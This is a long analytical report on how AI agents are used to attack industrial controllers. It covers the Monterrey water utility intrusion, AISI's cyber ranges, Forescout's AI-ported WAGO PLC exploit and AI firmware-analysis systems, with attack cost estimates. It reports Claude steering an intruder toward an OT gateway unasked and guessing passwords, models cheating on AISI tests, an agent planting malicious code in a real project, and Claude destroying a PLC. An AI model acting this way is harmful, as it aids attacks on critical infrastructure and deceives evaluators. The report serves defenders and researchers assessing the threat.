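The FBI has since published a more detailed warning about attackers who use AI, though it is not about controllers. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October 2026 against organizations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The warning calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order from President Trump requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

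Some of the attackers used ARTEX, a framework for autonomous penetration testing (trying to break into systems to find their weaknesses). This goes well beyond using AI to write a script for a person to run. The FBI describes AI agents that make decisions quickly, modify failed requests and try newly discovered credentials. It says attackers have used such tools at several stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft.

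The FBI's evidence is also more specific than that in the Siemens advisory. The FBI names a tool, describes traces that can distinguish it from other AI-driven activity, and lists addresses the attackers used. It reports that the attackers' servers held scripts for automating logins and trying passwords across many accounts. Defenders can compare these details with their own records, whereas the August advisory gives them no way to check whether a model wrote a particular script.

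All of the technical signs in the warning relate to websites, cloud services, login systems and office software, including a product for managing personnel, and none relates to a PLC or an engineering protocol. "Critical infrastructure" describes the organizations under attack, so an attack on a water utility could involve its email accounts or payroll records rather than its pumps. Skinner also reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at government bodies and infrastructure organizations, but neither agency has said that any of these intruders reached a controller.

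## From the office network towards the controllers: Monterrey and the Cooling Tower test

An intruder who has broken into a water utility's email or payroll system may still have to find the machines that link the office network to the industrial one, recognize what they are and get past their logins before reaching the pumps. In January 2026 an intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used AI models for this work and got as far as a login page. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated attack called Cooling Tower that also starts inside a network and ends with industrial controls, and one model has completed it.

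### The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government organizations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February. It then asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the part about the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number of victims at 11 government organizations plus the utility, while Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* puts it at nine agencies.

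The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Cybersecurity Help names the products as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-4.1, which was about nine months old by then.

The largest tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, which mapped the network, collected passwords and searched databases, among other things. Claude kept extending and repairing it during the intrusion. Dragos found that the modules used already public techniques. A second tool, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from basic to fully working in two days.

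Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it broadly. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had not asked for industrial systems, Claude recognized the gateway, classed it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

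A single password protected the web page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, listed default passwords and others that seemed likely for this utility, and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data from other systems, and Dragos found no evidence of a breach of the OT network. SecurityWeek also reported no sign that the attacker had gained any view of the utility's industrial operations.

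### More visible, but no new industrial capability

Dragos concludes that AI made OT "more visible to adversaries already operating within IT" but gave them no new capability specific to industrial systems. The details support both points. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and could easily have passed over a server running an unfamiliar product. Claude supplied the missing context, but its next steps would have been the same against any password-protected office web page. Dragos describes no commands to a PLC and no work on engineering protocols or firmware.

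Recognizing the gateway was probably not hard. vNode is a commercial product with public documentation, so anybody who looked up the name would have learned what it does. The advantage of a model is that it can check every server on a network this way, including those an intruder in a hurry would ignore.

Dragos also says that Claude cut tool development from days or weeks to hours and identified the gateway within hours of getting into the office network. The comparison with human attackers is the analysts' judgment, since nobody timed a person doing the same work on the same network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* warns that utilities now have much less time between a break-in and a possible effect on operations. WaterISAC took its facts from Dragos, so its warning is not independent confirmation.

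The recovered files have other limits as evidence. A script shows what the attacker had prepared, but only records from the victim's machines can show whether it ran and what it did. The attacker may have deleted some files or kept them elsewhere, and may have had industrial knowledge that doesn't appear in the files. The files also can't show how far the attacker would have got without AI, or what a correct password would have opened. It might have given access to a page of readings or a way to operate pumps, depending on how the utility had set up the gateway.

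Dragos, which sells monitoring for OT networks, uses the case to argue that firewalls, patches and strong passwords are still necessary but no longer enough, and that utilities also need to monitor those networks. In Monterrey, a password that was not on Claude's list apparently stopped the attacker.

### How the Cooling Tower test works

AISI measures how well models can carry out attacks by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. UC Today, a trade publication, describes one range, Cooling Tower, as simulating the disruption of industrial control systems. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its companion range, The Last Ones, simulates the theft of data from a company and has 32 steps.

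AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that specialists build the ranges as chains of steps that begin once the attacker has access to the network. Claude started from roughly the same point in Monterrey, but in a range the model works through the steps without human direction. AISI usually stops a run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

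The scoring of The Last Ones gives partial credit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones and counts how many a model reaches, and AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed. For Cooling Tower, AISI's April and May 2026 posts on the results report only whether a model finished, so it is unclear how many steps the failed runs completed. The first model to complete The Last Ones could not complete Cooling Tower, even though Cooling Tower has fewer steps.

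### Results from April to December 2026

That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, since it had failed before reaching that part of the test.

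In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the earlier version was internal, and that Anthropic gave the much stronger later version to the participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program.

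If the ten attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Some successes in AISI's tests may also be undeserved, because models sometimes cheat. Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of the runs that AISI checked for cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure covers AISI's cyber tests in general, and it is not known whether any of the three completed Cooling Tower runs involved cheating.

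The May score appears to be the latest for Cooling Tower. AISI has not devoted a later post to the range, and it has had less access to Anthropic's newer models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing in September, after an agent in an earlier AISI test had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

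AISI has meanwhile moved on to harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company's office and research networks and, despite its name, contains no industrial controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) explains that this range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately leave a route open. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research network.

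| Model (all from OpenAI) | Zero Energy result | Median time per run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never solved | – | – |

The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had 12 runs. The five hours in that headline presumably refers to the fastest run.

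The conditions favored the models. AISI had the models' safeguards against misuse switched off. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Zorz also reports that AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without doing so. Even so, models that can get through this network would probably soon get past the IT sections where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. How they would do on the industrial steps is unknown.

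These are all closed models, which their developers can monitor and withdraw. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind. The best one it had tested, GLM-5.2, got no further in The Last Ones than a closed model from November 2025, and a full run with it cost about $46. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, later completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI's July comparison does not report any open-weight model completing Cooling Tower.

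### What the simulation leaves out

AISI says its two early ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. These conditions make a large difference to an attack like the one in Monterrey, because two rounds of automated password guesses leave an obvious trace, and a utility watching its gateway could have cut off the intruder after the first round.

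The ranges are also entirely simulated, and AISI's posts mention neither physical controllers nor safety systems. In a real plant, safety controllers might prevent damage even after an intruder has taken over the main controls. But real equipment can also fail in ways that a simulation may not reproduce. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems, so even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt a service. For example, an agent that probes a 20-year-old PLC as freely as it would a web server might stop a pump by accident.

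It is also unclear how much Cooling Tower tests the analysis of protocols or firmware. AISI does not list the seven steps or mention controller firmware in its posts on the results. To disrupt a control system, a model presumably has to send it commands, which could mean working out an unfamiliar protocol or just using an operator's screen. AISI does test reverse engineering in The Last Ones and, along with other skills, in a set of shorter tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level of those shorter tasks, but AISI gives no separate figure for reverse engineering.

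Two tests from October 2026 go further into OT, although both come from companies that sell security services. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment. In one scenario, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This is better evidence than Cooling Tower that models can handle the industrial part of an attack, but a laboratory is very different from a working plant with staff on duty.

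The other test, by the security company Frenos, covered only planning. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. Sabin reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't compare these results with AISI's. A plan that looks complete may also fail because of an unexpected password, as Claude's did in Monterrey.

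### The route to the controller

The Monterrey intrusion and the Cooling Tower test are evidence mainly about the route to a controller, and the known obstacles in both were in ordinary IT. In Monterrey, a person chose the victim, gave Claude its tasks and could correct its course, whereas the model in Cooling Tower worked alone. But the builders of a test range make sure that a way through exists, and the Monterrey gateway may not have had one.

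In the cost formula, a cheaper route lowers m, the effort per further device. It could also raise N, the number of devices reached. Until now, an intruder without industrial knowledge might not have noticed the controllers behind an office network. If an AI agent can search a whole office network for a few hundred dollars, intruders can reach many of these controllers unless the owner has properly separated the office and controller networks.

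An easier route towards the controllers does not change F, the one-off effort of understanding a device model. F hardly matters for an S7-300 without a password, but to run code on one of WAGO's older 750-series controllers, an attacker would need a working exploit for that model. In Dragos' account of Monterrey, Claude wrote no such exploit, and AISI's published results do not show whether Mythos Preview could have written one.

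## Adapting an exploit to a second controller: the Forescout experiment

In September 2026 Forescout published an experiment in which Claude did write an exploit for one of those older WAGO controllers. A researcher helped it throughout, and Claude later ruined the controller. Forescout reported the cost, the time taken and the failures, so we can roughly estimate how much money and time it takes to port an exploit to industrial hardware with AI.

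### Two related controllers

The flaw, CVE-2021-31886, is one of the twelve Nucleus flaws in WAGO's 2021 advisory. It is in the file-transfer service and lets anyone who can reach that service run code on the controller without a password. Forescout had already built a working exploit for one WAGO model, the 750-852, and wanted to port it to another, the 750-831. CERT@VDE lists both models as affected, and WAGO has no update for either.

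The two models share the flawed component, but their firmware is laid out differently and the exploit depended on the layout.

The researchers started with the working exploit, a copy of the 750-831's firmware and a physical 750-831 running that firmware. They had no source code and no debugger to pause the PLC and inspect its memory. They used Claude Code, which could run a disassembler and decompiler, write its own scripts and try its exploits on the PLC.

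An attacker would find some of this hard to match. Second-hand controllers are for sale, but a working exploit for a sister model is harder to get. Forescout had, however, described its own in an earlier report. The company also knew the flaw well, so its researcher could tell when Claude was following a false lead. Someone new to the flaw might have followed those leads much further.

### Failures, help and a working exploit

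The researchers first used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked it to find the flaw, it pointed to a different part of the code, which may contain a separate, unknown flaw that they set aside for later. In another session, it misread the vulnerable code and produced an exploit that did not work, but its notes helped in the next session. With corrections from a researcher, Claude then confirmed that the 750-831 was vulnerable and made it crash.

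Getting the PLC to run chosen instructions took much longer. Claude tested wrong theories and decompiled unrelated code, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text the model could hold at once. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes the same limit in agents working on embedded firmware, which also had trouble keeping their notes consistent over time.

The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, in a version that could hold five times as much text, told it to ask for help when it was unsure about the firmware, and showed it where the flaw was in the code. Claude and a researcher went through the relevant functions together until Claude worked out why its attempts kept failing and found a way around the problem. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the success was due to the stronger model. Daniel dos Santos, who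 leads research at Forescout, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously" and needed help to focus on what to exploit and how.

After the first harmless test code ran, Claude produced two working payloads, the parts of an exploit that carry out the attacker's instructions, in 12 minutes. Forescout sees this speed as a sign that AI could increasingly automate what happens after a break-in. However, both payloads only sent network messages to prove that the code was running. Neither switched an output or changed a control program, so the experiment does not show that Claude could have operated a plant through the PLC.

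In a new session, the researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to extend the exploit into an implant, a hidden program through which an attacker could keep sending the PLC instructions. The model tried increasingly complex code on the device, and one version disabled the controller for good by writing to its permanent memory.

### What the port cost

The final stage of the port, not counting the implant, cost $535.74 in computing. The session lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. If the researcher was present for the whole session, labor at an assumed $150 an hour adds about $1,280. This brings the total to about $1,816, of which 70% is labor.

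The computing bill of $535.74 is higher than the amount of text suggests, since Forescout reports only about 1.3 million tokens of output and very little input. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), a security researcher's account of a similar experiment on ordinary software, reports that 30 million tokens with a slightly older Claude model cost about $30. At that rate, $535.74 would buy more than 500 million tokens. Most of the charge was presumably for the model rereading the record of the session at each new step, which makes a long session full of dead ends expensive.

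The average cost per device, F/N + m, falls as more devices share the work. In the table, m is $300, for the same two hours per further device as in the earlier example. The middle column uses the full $1,816 for F, and the last column uses only the computing cost, as if Claude had needed no help.

| Devices reached (N) | With the researcher (F = $1,816) | Without (F = $536) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,116 | $836 |
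| 10 | $482 | $354 |
| 100 | $318 | $305 |
| 1,000 | $302 | $301 |

Removing the researcher cuts the cost by 60% for a single target but by only 4% for 100 devices, because m makes up nearly all the cost at that scale.

N is probably modest here. The exploit was built for one model with one firmware version. It also needs the file-transfer service to be reachable, so it would fail on devices whose owners followed WAGO's advice to turn that service off. If the 2,000 to 4,000 exposed devices found in 2023 were spread evenly over the 21 models in WAGO's advisory, there would be roughly 100 to 200 of each model, though the real spread is surely uneven.

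An attacker could raise N by porting the exploit to the eight other models in the advisory that have the same flaw. If each port cost as much as this final stage, all eight would cost about $14,500 with a researcher and $4,300 without one. Some might be easier because Claude could reuse its notes, and others might run into new obstacles. Autonomy matters more here than in the table because one expert can supervise only so many sessions, while a group with enough money can run as many agents as it likes without one.

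These figures exclude the earlier sessions with Sonnet 4.6, any time the researcher spent between sessions, the ruined PLC, the discovery of the flaw, and the development of the original exploit. Forescout gives eight hours as the time for the final stage only, though Cybersecurity Dive reports it as the total time to working code. Developing the original exploit could easily have cost more than everything else. If it took one person four weeks (an invented figure), it cost $24,000 at the same hourly rate, or 13 times as much as the final stage. An attacker who obtained the exploit from somebody else would avoid that expense.

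### Would a person have done it more cheaply?

Forescout expects the cost and expertise needed to adapt exploits across related devices to fall substantially as models improve. It also concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the port without AI, faster and for less money, and kept the PLC working, and adds that this "is true right now".

At $150 an hour, $1,816 pays for about 12 hours of work, so porting the exploit by hand would have been cheaper if it took a researcher less time than that. If the researcher attended only half of the AI session, the break-even point falls to just under eight hours. Nobody ran the comparison, and Forescout gives no estimate of how long a manual port would take, although its researchers are well placed to make one.

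The forecast depends mainly on how much human help future models need. With nothing else changed, halving the price of computing would cut the cost of this port by 15%, while halving the researcher's time would cut it by 35%. Cheaper tokens would reduce the cost most once a model could work alone.

The experiment is weak evidence about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. It involved one target and one successful port, with no novices and no comparison group working without AI. It shows that an expert with Claude can port an exploit of this kind, which an expert without Claude could already do. Forescout also sells OT security products, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as growing. But it reported the ruined controller and the concession about human researchers, which a company intent on exaggerating would probably have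 left out.

Forescout has nevertheless changed its advice to owners. Its earlier report on such advanced attacks, which included a scenario of an attacker overriding a movable bridge's safety system, concluded that they "should likely not be near the top of your priority list". The company now asks owners to reconsider, and not to dismiss a flaw because it seems hard to exploit. The advice is sensible for a flaw with no update, but it is based more on the forecast than on the experiment, in which exploitation was still hard.

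Costs also vary widely with the type of flaw. The security company Claroty ran a similar test in October, after attackers targeted Danfoss refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced three known flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller and combined two of them to take full control of a laboratory device. The work took about 28 minutes and $6 of computing. With labor at $150 an hour, the total is about $76, or 4% of the cost of the WAGO port's final stage.

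Claude had only the flaws' public identifiers and categories, the firmware from Danfoss's website and some analysis tools, and had not seen Claroty's original research. But the flaws allowed bypassing the login and passing commands to the operating system, and neither requires precise control of the device's memory. Forescout calls exploiting a memory flaw on a PLC without source code or a debugger "a very different process". The Danfoss test also needed a person, because Claude confidently misread the login flaw until the researcher redirected it and supplied a better decompiling tool. Claroty also sells OT security, and its researchers already knew the right answer.

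### When a failed attempt destroys the device

On ordinary computers, an AI agent can fail repeatedly and keep trying. Heelan gave agents a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs web code), and they wrote more than 40 different exploits, solving most of the tasks in under an hour. Heelan argues that exploit development suits AI because an agent can search for a solution without human help and quickly check whether it has worked. The search is harder to automate when it must happen in the real environment, where one wrong action can end it. Heelan was referring to an intruder getting caught, but ruining a PLC also ends the search.

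Attackers can get around this by buying more units. Suppose they ruin five controllers at $500 each. The $2,500 loss exceeds the cost of the final stage of the port, but spread over 100 targets it adds only $25 per device. The loss matters much more if the equipment is rare or expensive, or if there are only a few targets. Rehosting the firmware would avoid these losses if the emulator reproduced the PLC's memory closely enough to reveal a destructive write.

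The limit also depends on what the attackers want. To keep hidden control of a pumping station, they need the PLC to keep working, and a failed attempt could lose them their access and alert the staff. If an exploit ruined one device in four, each device they controlled would cost a third more. But attackers who only want to stop the pumps may be satisfied with a crash or even a ruined controller, and Claude managed a crash before the expensive stage began.

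A ruined controller can be worse for its owner than a tampered one. An engineer can restore an altered control program from a backup, but a ruined PLC has to be replaced, and an identical unit may no longer be on sale. An attacker who meant only to spy or prepare for a later attack could ruin a controller by accident. Forescout recommends watching for repeated crashes and unexpected outgoing connections, since AI-written exploits may be unstable enough to be noticed this way.

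People with permission to test face the same hazard. Claude destroyed equipment the researchers owned while doing what they had asked. Forescout considers this kind of accident a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. A utility that wants an AI agent to test its PLCs should therefore give the agent a spare unit that is not connected to a pump.

### What stronger models might change

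The experiment used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer among the strongest models by September 2026, although Cybersecurity Dive presented it as a demonstration of what frontier AI can do. Forescout names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it wrote that Opus 4.6 generally had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own, and that the new model was "in a different league". This known weakness may explain much of the help Opus 4.6 needed in the experiment.

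The size of the gap is clearest in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Each agent was given a flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to turn them into a working exploit. The last column of the table shows the estimated cost of all 898 attempts divided by the number of successes.

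| Model | Working exploits | Average cost per attempt | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | about $260 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | not given | – |

GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt than Opus 4.6 but only a fifth as much per working exploit, because it succeeded eight times as often. Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 produced seven exploits, fewer than its predecessor, and spent much less time on each attempt.

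These results are only a rough guide to controllers. The agents in the benchmark had source code and could reset the target after a failure, and Wang and colleagues ran the main comparison with standard defenses turned off. An old PLC presumably has few such defenses, but an attacker would have neither its source code nor a way to reset it. The companies had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

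OpenAI has since produced exploits in much larger numbers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per working exploit. Each exploit gives a user who is already on a Linux computer full control of it. The cost per exploit is not far below the $1,816 for the WAGO port, but the pipeline produced 948 exploits in 30 hours, too many for a researcher to supervise each one as closely as Forescout's researcher did.

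Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who helped to develop the benchmark, expects AI to make it faster to adapt known exploits. In an interview for the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, Holz said that "the gap between ordinary cybercriminals and state-sponsored actors is narrowing", but that faster adaptation did not mean every municipal utility could be shut down tomorrow. Attackers still have to choose a target, get into its network and avoid detection. Holz also thinks the choice of model matters less than the tools it can use. This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the benchmark, where both ran in Claude Code. It fits the Danfoss test better, because a better tool helped Claude get past its mistake there.

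As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the WAGO port with a stronger model. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Forescout's next project used Claude to look for new flaws instead. If a stronger model used as much computing as Opus 4.6 did, ten attempts would cost only about $5,400, plus the price of any controllers it ruined. Testing the concession about human researchers would also require a few experts to port the same exploit without AI.

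## Finding new flaws in firmware with AI agents

Forescout's researchers already knew which flaw they wanted Claude to exploit. To find a new one, an analyst has to search the whole firmware without knowing where a flaw is or whether one exists. Since late 2025, several research groups have built systems of AI agents to do this. These systems cheaply produce long lists of suspected flaws in routers and similar devices, but people still have to check which are real. The groups have not reported testing their systems on PLC firmware.

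### Dividing the search among agents

A home router's firmware usually contains a small version of Linux, with hundreds of programs, scripts and settings files. A single flaw can span several of them. A web page might accept a device name from a user, a script might pass the name on, and a program in another folder might then run it as part of a command. To find such a flaw, an analyst traces outside input from where it enters the device to where it could do damage, and checks whether any code on the way makes it harmless. A single AI agent often loses track of early steps that turn out to matter later.

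*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FirmHive that splits the search among AI agents. One agent starts at the top folder and creates further agents for the folders and files that look relevant. These can create more, down to single functions in a program, and each agent reports back to the one that created it. A shared memory lets the system connect a weakness in one file with a route to it in another. FirmHive typically created about 250 agents for one firmware image (a file containing a device's firmware) when the task was to find complete routes from outside input to a dangerous operation.

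The test set had 49 images from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda, with nearly 64,000 files in total. The table compares FirmHive with two conventional analysis tools.

| Tool | Suspected flaws | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|
| SaTC | 644 | not given |
| Mango | 1,109 | 47.9% |
| FirmHive | 1,802 | 71% |

If these shares hold for the full lists, FirmHive found about 1,280 real flaws and Mango about 530. Nearly 600 of FirmHive's suspected flaws were of kinds that Mango does not look for, such as ways around a login. For the kinds that both tools cover, FirmHive's list was only 9% longer.

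The paper's abstract calls all 1,802 results vulnerabilities, but Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of 200. They judged 142 to be real and 42 to be false, and don't explain the other 16. They also checked 100 suspected flaws that FirmHive had rejected, and 26 were real. Their definition of a real flaw is fairly generous, because it includes flaws that an attacker can use only after joining the device's network and logging in with a valid password. They don't report how many of the flaws were new.

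FirmHive took an average of 2.3 hours and 17.4 million tokens per image. At about $1 per million tokens, roughly what Heelan paid for AI-written exploits, each image would cost $17. A single agent with the same tools used about 1% as many tokens but produced only 1.1 suspected flaws per image, against FirmHive's 36.8. The choice of model mattered less. In a test on ten of the images with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between 68.5% and 73% of each model's results were real. None of the four was much stronger than the others, so it is unclear how much today's best models would improve on this.

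### Running the firmware without the device

Testing a suspected flaw without the device requires rehosting, which often fails because the firmware waits for a missing chip to respond or looks for settings saved on the original device. Conventional rehosting tools have a fixed set of repairs and stop when none works.

In *FIRMCURE*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to work out repairs for each firmware image. Their system, FirmCure, first removes startup steps that only concern missing hardware. It then starts the firmware, reads the errors, makes a repair and tries again. For example, one TP-Link camera's firmware waited endlessly for a file that never appeared, and FirmCure got it past that point. The system ran 19 of 21 images well enough for their web pages to handle logins and settings, compared with four for the best conventional tool in the comparison.

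For the six images with published costs, FirmCure took 13 to 27 minutes per image and cost an average of $2.18. Hong and colleagues say the same repairs often take a person several hours. In the two failures, the agents spent most of the 45-minute limit on plausible repairs that didn't work.

*FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reported a much larger test in July 2026, on 10,033 images from a public collection of Linux firmware. In its system, one agent plans the repairs, and others handle startup files, saved settings and network connections. The system runs the firmware again after each round of changes to see whether they helped. Both papers used the conventional tool FirmAE as a baseline, and its success rate varied widely between test sets.

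| Test set | FirmAE | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| FirmAE's own benchmark, 1,122 images | 79.4% | 82.2% (FirmPilot) |
| Public collection, 10,033 images | 25.5% | 52.4% (FirmPilot) |
| FirmCure's selection, 21 images | 9.5% | 90.5% (FirmCure) |

FirmAE's repairs are designed for images like those in its own benchmark, so agents add little there and help most with unfamiliar firmware. The 90.5% is a poor guide to firmware in general because Hong and colleagues picked a small and deliberately varied set. FirmPilot's 52.4% comes from a far broader sample, but its test was easier to pass because any valid reply from a web page counted, even a login screen. FirmPilot could not unpack or register about a third of the images that failed, so they never ran.

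Shen and colleagues tried Claude Code on the same 10,033 images with the same 40-minute limit. It got a web page running on only 5.4% of them and used about 290 times as many tokens per image as FirmPilot. Claude Code apparently ran on the same DeepSeek model as FirmPilot, so the result reflects its lack of specialized tools and procedures more than the ability of Anthropic's models.

Rehosting makes flaws easier to test but does not find them by itself. With FirmCure, the researchers reproduced ten known flaws and found five new ones. All five were in one Totolink router that FirmAE could run just as well, and people confirmed them by hand. With FirmPilot, automated checks for known weaknesses gave 408 positive results. Manual checks confirmed 193 of them, but 163 were login problems such as default passwords and only 30 were known software flaws. The researchers also sent malformed input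 to the running firmware and recorded 8,603 signs of possible crashes, but they don't report confirming any as flaws.

### Why checking takes longer than finding

FirmHive reports about 37 suspected flaws per firmware image, of which about 26 are real. If checking each one took two hours (an invented figure), the whole list would take 74 hours and cost about $11,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $17 for the search. Halving the number of false alarms would save about $1,600, compared with less than $10 from halving the price of computing.

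An attacker has fewer suspected flaws to check than a defender. If 71% of those on the list are real, an attacker who checks them at random will find a real one after 1.4 checks on average, which takes less than three hours. Finding one that works without a password takes longer, and the attacker must then write an exploit. A defender who wants to remove every real flaw has to check the whole list, and will still miss some that the system rejected or never noticed.

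AI agents can check some of their findings themselves, but they may need a real device to do so. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes an agent that reported a flaw in the Bluetooth encryption of a small embedded device because the firmware contained blank keys. After the researchers pressed it to verify this, the agent examined traffic captured from the device. The traffic was not encrypted, and the firmware's settings left the suspicious code unused, so the agent withdrew its finding. The agent had asked for a Bluetooth sniffer so that it could make checks of this kind.

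The agents, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did noticeably worse when the researchers only asked them to find flaws. It helped to have them first identify the open-source software in the firmware, then look for known flaws that the manufacturer had not fixed in its copy. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text, the researchers set up separate agents for subjects such as Bluetooth and satellite positioning, much as FirmHive divides the work by folder and file. They give no success rate or cost for the firmware work, but they say that most of the suspected flaws their agents reported in Windows drivers, which they also analyzed without source code, were false alarms.

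Checking a PLC is even harder. A router that crashes during a test usually restarts, and a replacement is cheap. But a plant can't lend out the PLC that runs its pumps for a test that could ruin it, as one test ruined Forescout's PLC.

### Encryption that a device can undo

Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware so that outsiders can't analyze it. *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes how the security company Bishop Fox tested this protection on a SonicWall virtual firewall, which is network security software that runs on ordinary servers. The company gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the encrypted firmware and decrypted files copied from a running firewall with a different firmware version. Claude recovered the key and decrypted the firmware.

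This was possible because the firewall has to decrypt its own updates, so its files contained everything needed to recover the key. This kind of encryption gives little secrecy once someone has access to a running copy of the device. A key inside a separate security chip would presumably be harder to get. Decrypting signed firmware does not let an attacker install an altered version.

A senior researcher at Bishop Fox had already broken the encryption by hand, so the testers knew a solution existed. They estimated that the earlier work took several days and Claude's took "a few sessions of light supervision", but didn't give hours or a price. They stepped in twice, once when Claude kept pursuing a failing approach and once to give a technical hint. Bishop Fox, which sells security testing, describes Claude's performance as senior-level skill with junior-level autonomy. Forescout's experience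 with Claude was similar.

Wetzels and colleagues found no encryption in the OT firmware they examined, so encryption doesn't hinder the analysis of most old controllers. If a manufacturer added it now, it would delay an analyst using AI by perhaps a few days per product, and it would also make it harder for owners to examine their own equipment.

### From routers to industrial controllers

Hong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of firmware: those built on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, those built on a real-time operating system such as VxWorks, and those with no operating system. FirmHive, FirmCure and FirmPilot all worked on Linux firmware. Some newer PLCs also run Linux, so the results for routers are probably a reasonable guide to those. Many older PLCs use real-time systems, which guarantee that a task finishes on time. WAGO's older 750-series models run one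 of these, Nucleus.

Real-time firmware is often one large program without folders or separate files, so FirmHive would have no obvious way to divide it at the start. Its method of tracing input from function to function could still work if a decompiler supports the processor, but the analyst would first have to find where the functions begin and which ones deal with the network.

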